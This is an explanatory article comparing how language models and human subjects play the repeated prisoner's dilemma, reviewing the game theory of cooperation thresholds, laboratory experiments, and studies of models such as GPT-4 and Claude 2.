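# How language models and people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma: immediate payoff or long-term strategy

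## What separates short-term from long-term play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Social scientists use the game to model arms races and price wars. Many such conflicts recur between the same parties, so in the repeated (or iterated) prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play several rounds and can respond to each other's earlier choices.

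Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the game too, because its rules fit in a few lines of text. Researchers have them play it to learn how the models might act when dealing with others on someone's behalf, and whether they could replace human volunteers in experiments. The published results disagree. In some studies, models take the immediate gain where people would protect a profitable relationship. In others, models cooperate more than people do, or play much the same way however long the game is likely to last. Understanding the disagreement takes a little game theory about when cooperation benefits a player and how much we can infer from a player's choices.

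### When cooperation pays

Most studies use the payoffs from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5 points), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating with a defector (0). Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it pays more whatever the other player does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, calls this strict dominance. In a single round, a player who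 cares only about points should therefore defect.

When more rounds may follow, a player has to weigh future payoffs as well as the immediate one. Experimenters usually set this up by having the game continue after each round with a fixed probability, δ, and otherwise end. (Some studies report the stopping probability w instead, so δ = 1 − w.) A game with δ = 0.75 lasts four rounds on average. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, because that round may not happen. A point two rounds away is worth δ², and so on.

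Suppose the other player follows grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects once and then defecting forever. Steady cooperation earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1−δ). Defection earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1−δ). At δ = 0.75, cooperation earns 12 points and defection 8. At δ = 0.25, cooperation earns 4 and defection 5.33. The two are equal at δ = 0.5, because the defector gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in every later round, and the expected number of later rounds is exactly one.

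Grim trigger is the harshest punishment available, so 0.5 is the lowest δ at which steady mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Milder punishments require a higher δ to sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, forgives a defector who returns to cooperation. Someone facing it can defect once and gain 2 points, then cooperate while the partner retaliates and lose 3 points, after which mutual cooperation resumes. This is unprofitable only if 3δ is at least 2, so tit-for-tat sustains cooperation when δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.6, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 7.81 points against tit-for-tat, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation.

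Both calculations assume that players know their partner's strategy, which they usually do not. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) deals with this through risk dominance, a test borrowed from the study of coordination problems. Cooperation is risk-dominant if grim trigger is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires δ of at least 0.6. At δ = 0.55, cooperation earns more than defection against a partner who is certain to play grim trigger (6.67 to 6.22), but less when the partner is equally likely to play either strategy (3.94 to 4.22), because half the time the cooperator is exploited in the first round. As δ grows, cooperation requires less confidence in the partner. At δ = 0.75, grim trigger is the better choice if there is more than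 a 20% chance that the partner is also playing it.

The thresholds depend on the payoffs. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) includes one series of games in which mutual cooperation paid 10, cooperating against a defector paid 0, defecting against a cooperator paid 10 + x and mutual defection paid x. The grim-trigger threshold in these games is x/10, so cooperation can be sustained from δ = 0.2 when x = 2, but only from δ = 0.8 when x = 8. Two studies that report the same δ may therefore have given their players quite different incentives to cooperate.

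Even when δ is far above every threshold, cooperation is not the only equilibrium. The best reply to a partner who defects in every round is to do the same, so permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium at any δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not mean most people will cooperate.

### Known and unknown endings

Long-term play depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they know that the game has exactly ten rounds, both should defect in round ten, because no rounds follow it. Nothing done in round nine can then affect round ten, so both should defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so this argument, called backward induction, predicts defection from the first round to the last.

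According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. They must also remain certain after a run of cooperative rounds that no such player would have produced. A small doubt is enough to make the argument fail. The entry describes a 1982 result by the economist David Kreps and colleagues that if players think there is some chance that their partner is using tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which two rational players cooperate until close to the end.

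In the last round, defecting is best whatever a player believes about the partner. Over ten rounds against a known grim-trigger player, cooperating throughout earns 30 points, defecting throughout earns 14, and cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32, the highest possible score. Waiting until the last round to defect takes a little foresight, but not full backward induction. So cooperating through round nine is not an obvious mistake, but cooperating in round ten is one for a player who cares only about points.

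### Strategies as five numbers

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are plans that specify a move for every situation that can arise. Such plans can be conveniently written as memory-one strategies, which look back only one round. A memory-one strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is (1; 1, 0, 1, 0). The player cooperates in the first round, cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after being exploited, cooperates after exploiting the partner (copying the partner's cooperation), and defects after mutual defection. The other common strategies, as Pal and colleagues define them, differ by a digit or two.

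| Strategy | Round one | Both cooperated | I was exploited | I exploited | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | small | 1 | small |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

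Win-stay, lose-shift means repeating the last move if it earned 5 or 3 and switching if it earned 1 or 0. Forgiver differs from tit-for-tat only in the last column, where it offers a way out of mutual defection.

That generosity leaves Forgiver open to exploitation. A partner who defects in every round earns 5, then 1 while Forgiver retaliates, then 5 again when Forgiver returns to cooperation. Each pair of rounds is worth 5 + δ to the defector and 3 + 3δ to a cooperator, so the defector earns more for every δ below 1. Win-stay, lose-shift has the same weakness at these payoffs. Both strategies sustain cooperation in a game that never ends, but both can be exploited in any game that might end, however remote the end. Cooperative play can therefore look patient and sensible without being an equilibrium.

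No strategy is best against everyone. Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments but finished fourteenth of fifty in a later, nearly identical tournament, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Permanent defection earns the most against players who ignore past moves, while permanent cooperation earns the most if the other players all use grim trigger and the future is long enough.

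Every conditional strategy in the table relies on direct reciprocity, in which I cooperate with you because you can reward or punish me later. When partners change each round, cooperation can still survive through indirect reciprocity, in which third parties treat me according to how I treated others. Players then need to see one another's records and have a good chance of playing again with somebody. Tewolde and colleagues explain that a list of past moves alone may not be enough, because a defection could be an attempt to cheat or a justified punishment of a cheat. To tell which it was, players need to know who the partner was and how that partner had behaved before.

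### How a language model becomes a player

Experimenters have to describe the whole game to a language model in text. In a typical set-up, Pal and colleagues tell the model that it will interact with another agent over several rounds, that each side chooses L or R, and how many points each combination earns. L is the cooperative move, but the prompt never uses the words "cooperate", "defect" or "prisoner's dilemma", a sensible precaution because the models' training text includes decades of writing about the game. The researchers then give the model the previous round's moves and points and ask for a single character with no explanation.

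Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B each answered five questions, 50 times per question. The first was what to do in round one, and the other four were what to do after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The share of L answers to each question gives one of the five numbers in a memory-one strategy. The settings were chosen to make the answers nearly repeatable, so the 50 runs measure how consistently a model gives the same answer and are not comparable to a sample of 50 people.

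More often, researchers have models play the game round by round. After each round they add the new moves to the history and send it all again, since the model retains nothing between calls. Pal and colleagues also did this, in ten-round games between pairs of models. This method shows how models fare together, but it can conceal their strategies. Two players using any of the strategies in the table except permanent defection will cooperate in every round, so the record won't show whether either would retaliate against a defection or keep cooperating. Asking about all four outcomes reveals the difference, but it gives the model a history it did not play.

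Prompts differ in details that matter a good deal. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) has a model play 30 rounds. The model sees only the last ten and is told nothing about the ending except that another round is likely. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), the players are told there is a 70% chance of another round, can exchange a short message before each move, and are warned that a player may occasionally take an action by mistake. The warning gives them a reason to forgive a defection, and the messages let them make promises, so δ is not the only source of cooperation in that game.

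*The Memory Curse* (2026) goes further by telling the model that there is a 99% chance of another round, that its current action may influence the other player's later decisions, and that its goal is to maximise total payoff "in the long run rather than only the current-round payoff". This design is reasonable for studying how memory affects cooperation, the paper's subject, but it can't test whether a model looks ahead unprompted, because the prompt already tells it to.

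### What a choice reveals

Short-sighted, or myopic, play means choosing the move with the highest payoff in the current round and ignoring later rounds. With these payoffs, a short-sighted player who cares only about points always defects. But defection alone doesn't show that a player is short-sighted, and much of the difficulty in this literature comes from assuming that it does.

Even a far-sighted player defects in a known last round, when δ is too low, and against a partner who never reacts. Defecting against someone who always cooperates earns 5 instead of 3 in every round, so it is the better choice however patient the player is. Against someone who always defects, it earns 1 instead of 0. Distrust can also justify defection, as can wanting to learn what sort of partner one has. An early defection is a quick way to find out, but a grim-trigger partner will never cooperate again after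 it.

Cooperation is no easier to interpret, because it doesn't require foresight. A player might cooperate unconditionally, or because they care about the partner's points. Anyone who values a partner's point at more than two-thirds of one of their own will cooperate even in a single round.

*The Memory Curse* shows that a prompt can supply the answer, and *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) shows that the scoring can also go wrong. Its models played 15 rounds at the standard payoffs. They saw the current round number but had no information about when the game would end. The first version of the paper still scored them against backward induction, which applies only if players know when the game will end or at least an upper limit on its length. By that standard, their cooperation, which stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15, departed from rational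 play. The second version withdrew the comparison because conditional cooperation is an equilibrium for players who expect the game to go on.

A cooperation rate, the share of choices that are cooperative, reveals little by itself about whether a player is thinking long-term. Changes in play are far more informative, and one test is to vary the prospect of future rounds while holding everything else fixed. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, adopted a design from experiments with people, in which some sessions have a stated δ and others a stated number of rounds. Pal and colleagues added a version in which the prompt rules out any further interaction, so a model that cooperates there is not doing so for the sake of later rounds.

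The other test is to vary the opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* uses five fixed opponents: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Permanent defection is the best reply to the first three at any δ, so only games against tit-for-tat and grim trigger can show whether a player gives up a gain now for the sake of later rounds. The cleanest version of this test, for human subjects, is in *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), where subjects play against a computer that they know follows grim trigger. They don't have to guess its strategy and have little reason to be kind to it, and their best policy is to cooperate if δ is above 0.5 and defect if it is below. The design also exposes a mistake that short-sightedness cannot explain, which is returning to cooperation after defecting. The computer will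 never cooperate again, so a subject who does this loses points both now and later.

These tests distinguish short-sightedness, a fixed disposition to cooperate, and insensitivity to the horizon, which a cooperation rate alone cannot separate. A short-sighted player defects at δ = 0.9 as readily as at 0.25, even against a partner known to punish. A player with a fixed disposition to cooperate does so at either value, in a single round, and after being exploited. Insensitivity to the horizon is broader and covers any player whose choices do not change with the expected or known length of the game. That includes both of these players, but also one who plays tit-for-tat at every δ, who responds to the partner's moves and ignores the odds of another round without being short-sighted or cooperating unconditionally. Short-sightedness also comes in degrees. A player who values a point in the next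 round at 60% of a point now treats a δ of 0.75 as if it were 0.45, and will defect against grim trigger at 0.75 but cooperate at 0.9.

How much an unchanging strategy counts against a player depends on the values of δ tested. Pal and colleagues used 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two of their five models hardly changed their play. But grim trigger is an equilibrium at all four values, so a player could use it throughout and still be consistent with the theory. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the same payoffs and raised the chance that the game ends after each round from 10% to 25% and then to 75%. At 75%, δ is 0.25, which is too low for any threat of punishment to make cooperation worthwhile, so a player who still cooperates must have some reason other than future points.

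## How far ahead do human players look?

In laboratory games played for money, people look ahead to the extent that they cooperate more when later rounds are likely and less as a known last round approaches. But they learn much of this behavior over several games, and when the payoffs make cooperation risky, many defect from start to finish.

### Games ended by a die

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether people cooperate more in longer games because they care about what happens next or just because the games are longer. In the experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles played for money. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on, with δ set at 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the other half, everyone knew the game would last one, two or four rounds, the average lengths at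 those values of δ. Each student played up to ten games under each condition, always with a new partner. The table gives cooperation rates over all rounds, from the fourth game on.

| Expected number of rounds | Ended by a die | Known length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |

In games expected to last four rounds, students already cooperated more in the first round if a die roll would end the game (46%) than if they knew the length (35%). By round four, the rates had fallen to 35% and 11%. The 11% rate is close to the rate in single-round games, so students treated a known last round much like a single-round game.

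Dal Bó also used two payoff tables that differed only slightly. In both, a player earned 100 points for exploiting a cooperator and 10 for being exploited. Mutual cooperation earned each player 65 points in the first table and 75 in the second, while mutual defection earned 35 and 45. The grim-trigger threshold is therefore 0.54 in the first table and 0.45 in the second, so at δ = 0.5 grim trigger can sustain cooperation only in the second. At that δ, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first table and 19% with the second. The small change in payoffs had a large effect, but most rounds with the second table still didn't end in mutual cooperation.

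Misjudging how long the game will last doesn't explain the shortfall. According to the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette, students estimated that a game with δ = 0.75 would last 3.81 rounds on average, slightly below the correct answer of four.

### What people learn with practice

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave 266 New York University students far more practice. Each student played between 23 and 77 games and was randomly rematched after each one. The payoff was 50 for exploiting a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for being exploited. The payoff for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 0.5 or 0.75. The last two columns give cooperation rates over all rounds of all games.

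| Reward for mutual cooperation | Lowest δ for a cooperative equilibrium | Lowest δ for risk dominance | Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | Cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 18% | 59% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 35% | 76% |

Similar students in the same laboratory cooperated between 10% and 76% of the time, depending on the reward for mutual cooperation and the probability of another round, δ. Whether cooperation is risk-dominant, a test that allows for doubt about the partner, distinguishes the high rates from the low ones better than whether a cooperative equilibrium exists. The test is imperfect, though, because with a reward of 48 and δ = 0.5, cooperation was risk-dominant and students still defected about two-thirds of the time.

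Little of this pattern was visible at the start. When the reward was 40, students cooperated more in their first game at δ = 0.5 (40%) than at δ = 0.75 (26%). The differences between conditions grew with practice. When cooperation could not be an equilibrium, the share of students opening with it fell from 29% in games that began within their first ten rounds to under 6% after 110 rounds. Over the same span, the share rose from 47% to 71% when cooperation was risk-dominant and fell from 31% to 22% when it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant.

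The survey, which pools 15 papers and 2,415 subjects, contains the same pattern on a larger scale. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted equations that relate first-round cooperation to δ and the payoffs, separately for the first, seventh and fifteenth game. Putting the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 into those equations gives these rates:

| | Single round (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
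| First game | 43% | 51% | 56% | 58% |
| Seventh game | 20% | 43% | 56% | 63% |
| Fifteenth game | 10% | 43% | 64% | 75% |

These values are fitted rather than observed, and the equations smooth over any jump at a threshold. Still, they are probably the closest thing to a human benchmark for the payoffs that most studies of language models use. Moving from a single round to δ = 0.9 raises cooperation by about 15 points in the first game and by 65 in the fifteenth.

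Some of the learning has little to do with calculating the value of the future. In the survey's data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, which makes sense if they were learning how cooperative the other players were. They were also 6 points more likely to open with cooperation if the previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five. When δ is known, the length of one game doesn't help predict the length of the next, so here people were reacting to luck.

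### What strategies lie behind the averages

A cooperation rate of 50% could mean that everyone cooperates half the time, or that half the players reciprocate and the others never cooperate. Researchers have estimated the mix by finding the combination of strategies that best fits people's moves, with some allowance for mistakes. In a later experiment, which circulated in 2015 and appeared in 2019, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked subjects to state their strategies as complete plans. They used the same payoffs as in 2011. Their survey gives these shares:

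| Condition | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 32, δ = 0.5 | 53% | 6% | 5% | 0% |
| Reward 32, δ = 0.75 | 47% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Reward 32, δ = 0.9 | 14% | 17% | 39% | 2% |
| Reward 48, δ = 0.75 | 12% | 35% | 30% | 8% |

The rest chose other plans, including a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. Across six studies, always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together made up the majority in 15 of 17 conditions. Win-stay, lose-shift never had a sizeable share.

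Permanent defection is common, but most of it doesn't indicate short-sightedness. With a reward of 32 and δ = 0.5, no threat of punishment can make cooperation worthwhile, so the 53% who always defected made the right choice. Permanent defection by the 12% in the bottom row is harder to justify, because cooperation there has the higher expected payoff unless the partner is very unlikely to reciprocate.

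Most cooperation in repeated play seems to be motivated by later payoffs. In an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens, which the survey describes, players could submit one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. They cooperated more when the game might go on, and few returned a partner's cooperation in a last round. Other studies in the survey found that generosity in a game of giving money away doesn't predict cooperation where cooperation can be an equilibrium, although it does where cooperation can't.

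People who are better at working out consequences might be expected to cooperate more. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) grouped subjects by their scores on an intelligence test. According to the survey, which describes an earlier version of the study, the groups played alike in their first game at a high δ, but only the higher-scoring group then learned to cooperate. At a lower δ there was no such difference. The survey covered only this study on the question and concluded that there was no robust evidence linking intelligence to cooperation. The result is consistent with intelligence affecting cooperation through learning, and only when there is something to gain from cooperating.

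### Why people cooperate when they know the last round

A third of Dal Bó's students cooperated in the first round of a game that they knew would last four rounds, although backward induction predicts defection from the start. As already mentioned, a little doubt about the partner can make this cooperation rational. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson gave this explanation in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982).

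In a ten-round game with the standard payoffs, playing tit-for-tat against a partner who always defects earns 9 points, one fewer than defecting throughout. Against a partner who also plays tit-for-tat, it earns 30 points, while defecting throughout earns 14. If the partner must be one of these two types, starting with cooperation is worthwhile when the chance that they play tit-for-tat is greater than 1 in 17.

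A calculating player who is not a reciprocator benefits from imitating one, because the first defection reveals the pretence and the partner will stop cooperating. Even with two rounds left, a player whose partner is still cooperating earns 5 and then 1 by defecting at once, but 3 and then 5 by waiting a round. Two calculating players can each suspect that the other is only pretending and still cooperate, since neither wants to end a profitable arrangement early. They start defecting in the last few rounds, when they have less future payoff to protect.

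*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reviews tests of this model, which have had mixed results. In a 1993 experiment, James Andreoni and John Miller varied the chance that a subject's partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat. People cooperated more when the chance was 50% than when it was 0.1%, as the model predicts. In 2015, Cox and colleagues showed players how their partners had behaved in an earlier game. This should have removed the uncertainty that the model depends on, yet cooperation went up.

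Embrey and colleagues also ran an experiment in which students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. In the eight-round games with payoffs more favourable to cooperation, the share of students opening with cooperation rose to nearly 90%, while cooperation in the final rounds fell. Among pairs that got past round one, the most common round for the first defection moved earlier by about one round for every ten games. This is a very slow form of backward induction. When the researchers fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% in this condition, but it soon fell below 10% in the other three.

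People learn to defect in the endgame. In every experiment Embrey and colleagues examined with games of eight or more rounds, less than half of play in the first game fitted a plan of cooperating with a cooperative partner until some chosen round and defecting from then on. Early on, people switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. By the last game, more than three-quarters of play fitted this plan in all but one condition.

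Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it, rather than because people get lost reasoning back through so many rounds. In the experiment, the researchers compared an eight-round game with a strong temptation to defect and a four-round game with a weaker one. They chose the payoffs so that, in both games, a player had to believe there was roughly a 40% chance that the partner would reciprocate for cooperation to be worthwhile. First-round cooperation was similar in both, mostly between 40% and 60%, even though the eight-round game has twice as many steps to reason through.

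Some players don't fit this strategic account. In a study by Mao and colleagues (2017), described by Embrey and colleagues, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Defection gradually moved to earlier rounds, then mostly stabilized by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never defected first, even though this cost them a significant amount.

### Fixed partners and strangers

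If people cooperate to protect a relationship, they should cooperate less when their partners keep changing. Dal Bó reports an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs with δ = 0.9, in which people who kept the same partner cooperated 55% of the time and people who changed partners every round cooperated 6% of the time. Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison over 100 rounds, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) gives the cooperation rates in that experiment as 56.1% for 92 people with fixed partners and 28.5% for 96 people whose partners were shuffled. The rates for fixed partners are nearly the same in both experiments, but the rates for changing partners are far apart. One plausible reason is that the temptation to defect was smaller in the second experiment, where defecting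 against a cooperator gained 1 point instead of the 2 in the standard payoffs. Friederike Mengel's 2018 review compared fixed and changing partners across many prisoner's dilemma experiments. According to Embrey and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, it also emphasised the payoffs, in particular the temptation to exploit a cooperator and the risk of being exploited.

Cooperation among strangers can recover when people can hold each other to account. Camera and Casari, in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future* (2009), found that anonymous groups could sustain cooperation, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing others helped significantly. Their subjects mostly used strategies that were selective about whom to punish. People also act on a stranger's reputation, at least when the record is easy to read. The best-known evidence for this indirect reciprocity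 comes from a giving game, not a prisoner's dilemma. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski (2000) let people give money to others who would never be able to return the favour, and they gave more often to those who had been generous to third parties.

### What a fair comparison with models requires

A human cooperation rate means little unless we know the payoffs, δ, how much practice the players had, whether partners stayed together and whether anyone knew which round was last. At the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, the fitted human rate is 58% in a first game and 75% in a fifteenth, so a model that cooperates 65% of the time is more cooperative than people in their first game but less cooperative than people in their fifteenth.

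Practice is the easiest of these to overlook. A language model is in the same position as a first-time player unless its prompt includes a record of previous games, while published human rates usually come from later games. For example, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* repeated Dal Bó's design with six models and compared them with human figures that pooled both of his payoff tables and left out each student's first three games.

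Average cooperation rates can also mislead because a human group is typically a mixture of permanent defectors and reciprocators, while a single model with the same rate might be choosing at random. The choice of human group matters even when comparing how cooperation changes with δ. A model that cooperates in the first round 55% of the time at both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 is close to people in their first game, whose rate rises from 51% to 58%, but far from people in their fifteenth, whose rate rises from 43% to 75%.

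## Do models chase immediate payoffs more than people do?

It depends on the model. In studies where models and people played the same game, some models cooperated far less than people and others far more. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cooperated for as long as its partner did. It stood out for not returning to cooperation after a defection, yet its play is the best-known evidence that models take the immediate gain.

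### GPT-4 and a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play 144 different games in which two players each have two choices. The models were GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated this. The models replied with a single letter, F or J, so they could not work through the game in writing.

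The researchers scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had played in its favour. GPT-4 did best overall, with 0.85. It scored 0.87 in games of the prisoner's dilemma type and 0.80 in games where players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. A high score doesn't indicate cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma that the researchers later examined closely, a player earned 10 points for exploiting a cooperator, 8 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation therefore score 0.8, and a player can only score higher by exploiting the other player.

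The models also played this game against three simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. The third program tested whether a model would forgive a single defection, and GPT-4 did not. It cooperated in the first round and then defected in all nine remaining rounds. GPT-4 still rarely went back to cooperating when Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, the units of payment, the cover story and the length of the game.

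The results against all three programs give a fuller picture. The table shows the share of rounds in which each model defected.

| Partner | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | text-davinci-003 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 90% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Always defects | 90% | 80% | 40% | 0% |

A short-sighted player would have defected in every round. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with the program that always cooperated, Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and a copy of itself. It played grim trigger through the last round of a game of known length, even though defecting in that round would have earned it 2 more points at no risk. Claude 2 is a much better example of a model that takes the immediate gain. It earned 98 points against the program that always cooperated, while GPT-4 earned 80. But Claude 2 earned only 68 against GPT-4, which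 retaliated, while two copies of GPT-4 earned 80 each.

Refusing to forgive also earned GPT-4 more points. The program that defected once never retaliated, so each further defection against it earned 10 points instead of 8. GPT-4 finished with 90 points, while text-davinci-003, which defected in only one round, finished with 74. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the best possible reply. When they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, a sentence borrowed from experiments with people, it started cooperating again after the defection, as people tend to do when told the same thing.

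Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 attends mainly to the immediate context and may lack long-term planning, because it played no differently in the last round or when they varied the chance of another round. This is evidence that GPT-4 did not adjust to how long the game would last, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 favored immediate payoffs.

### Failing to take turns

The second game that Akata and colleagues examined closely is called Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same activity, the one who prefers it earns 10 points and the other earns 7. If they choose differently, both earn nothing. People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns, which earns each of them an average of 8.5 points a round.

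GPT-4 played ten rounds with a program that alternated between options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two matched in half the rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by alternating with the program.

GPT-4 lost points in the rounds when it stubbornly refused to go along with its partner, since going along would have earned it 7 points instead of 0. The refusal looks selfish, but a player who cared only about the current round and could predict its partner's move would have taken turns.

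GPT-4 could predict the other player's moves but didn't use its predictions when choosing its own. When asked for the other player's next move, it predicted correctly from round five onwards, or from round three when the same game was presented as one between two strangers.

That observation led the researchers to a remedy they call social chain-of-thought. They first ask the model to predict the other player's move, then to choose its own based on that prediction. With this prompt, GPT-4 began taking turns from round five. The two players matched in 80% of rounds, up from 50%, which works out to 71 points instead of 50.

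### What the games with people measured

Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people online to play both games against GPT-4, ten rounds of each. One group played against the ordinary version of GPT-4, and another played against the version with social chain-of-thought. The researchers told participants that the other player might be a person or an artificial agent, and afterwards asked which they thought it was.

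In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched GPT-4's choice more often and scored higher when it was prompted to make predictions before choosing, a method called social chain-of-thought. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no difference to people's scores. Participants were also more likely to think GPT-4 was human when it used this method.

These results are useful for making a model a better partner, but they don't show whether people would have played less selfishly than GPT-4, because every participant played against GPT-4 rather than another person. No participant faced the program that defected once, either. The paper's contrast between GPT-4 and human players therefore rests on earlier research, much of it about games with no known last round. Embrey and colleagues found that people learn to defect towards the end of games of known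 length. GPT-4, by contrast, kept cooperating with a cooperative partner to the last round.

### Ten participants and a table that doesn't add up

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) conclude in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* that people keep cooperating over the long term, while models "often favor exploitative adjustments over sustained mutual benefit". If that were well supported, it would be the most direct answer available to this section's question.

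In the first part of the study, a tournament modelled on Axelrod's, language models played against 240 classical strategies, including the entries to his original tournament and many added since. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some games lasted 50 rounds, which both players knew, and others had a 5% chance of ending after each round (δ = 0.95). The researchers ran each pairing 20 times. Unlike Pal and colleagues, they named the game in the prompt and called the moves "cooperate" and "defect". They don't name the models in the main text.

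The researchers report that the models scored about as well as the best classical strategies or better. The models were also nice (they did not defect first), provocable and generous, and they often settled into mutual cooperation with very cooperative partners. These results do not suggest that the models prefer to exploit their partners.

In the second part of their study, Singh and colleagues tested how players adapt by changing the opponent's strategy halfway through a game. When a cooperative opponent began defecting, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. The researchers describe this as a return to a balanced response. But while the opponent keeps defecting, a model earns 0 each time it cooperates, instead of the 1 it would earn by defecting. The models may be cooperating out of generosity or by mistake, but they aren't exploiting the opponent.

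Ten people each played against an opponent with a fixed strategy, an opponent that switched strategy, and the model that had done best in the tournament. The table gives the paper's averages for people and for the model. The last column shows the most that a player with that cooperation rate could earn. It is not from the paper, but was calculated from the payoffs as a check.

| Player and opponent | Rounds to adapt | Cooperation rate | Reported points per round | Highest possible points per round |
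|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, fixed strategy | 3.2 | 78.5% | 4.12 | 3.43 |
| Model, fixed strategy | 2.1 | 81.4% | 4.25 | 3.37 |
| People, switched strategy | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| Model, switched strategy | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 | 3.66 |
| People, against the model | 4.9 | 69.1% | 3.95 | 3.62 |

The cooperation rates lean against the conclusion, but only weakly. The model cooperated more than people in both of the conditions they shared, by about 3 points against the fixed strategy and 4.5 points against the one that switched. Neither gap means much, because there were ten participants and every rate has a margin of 4 to 5 points.

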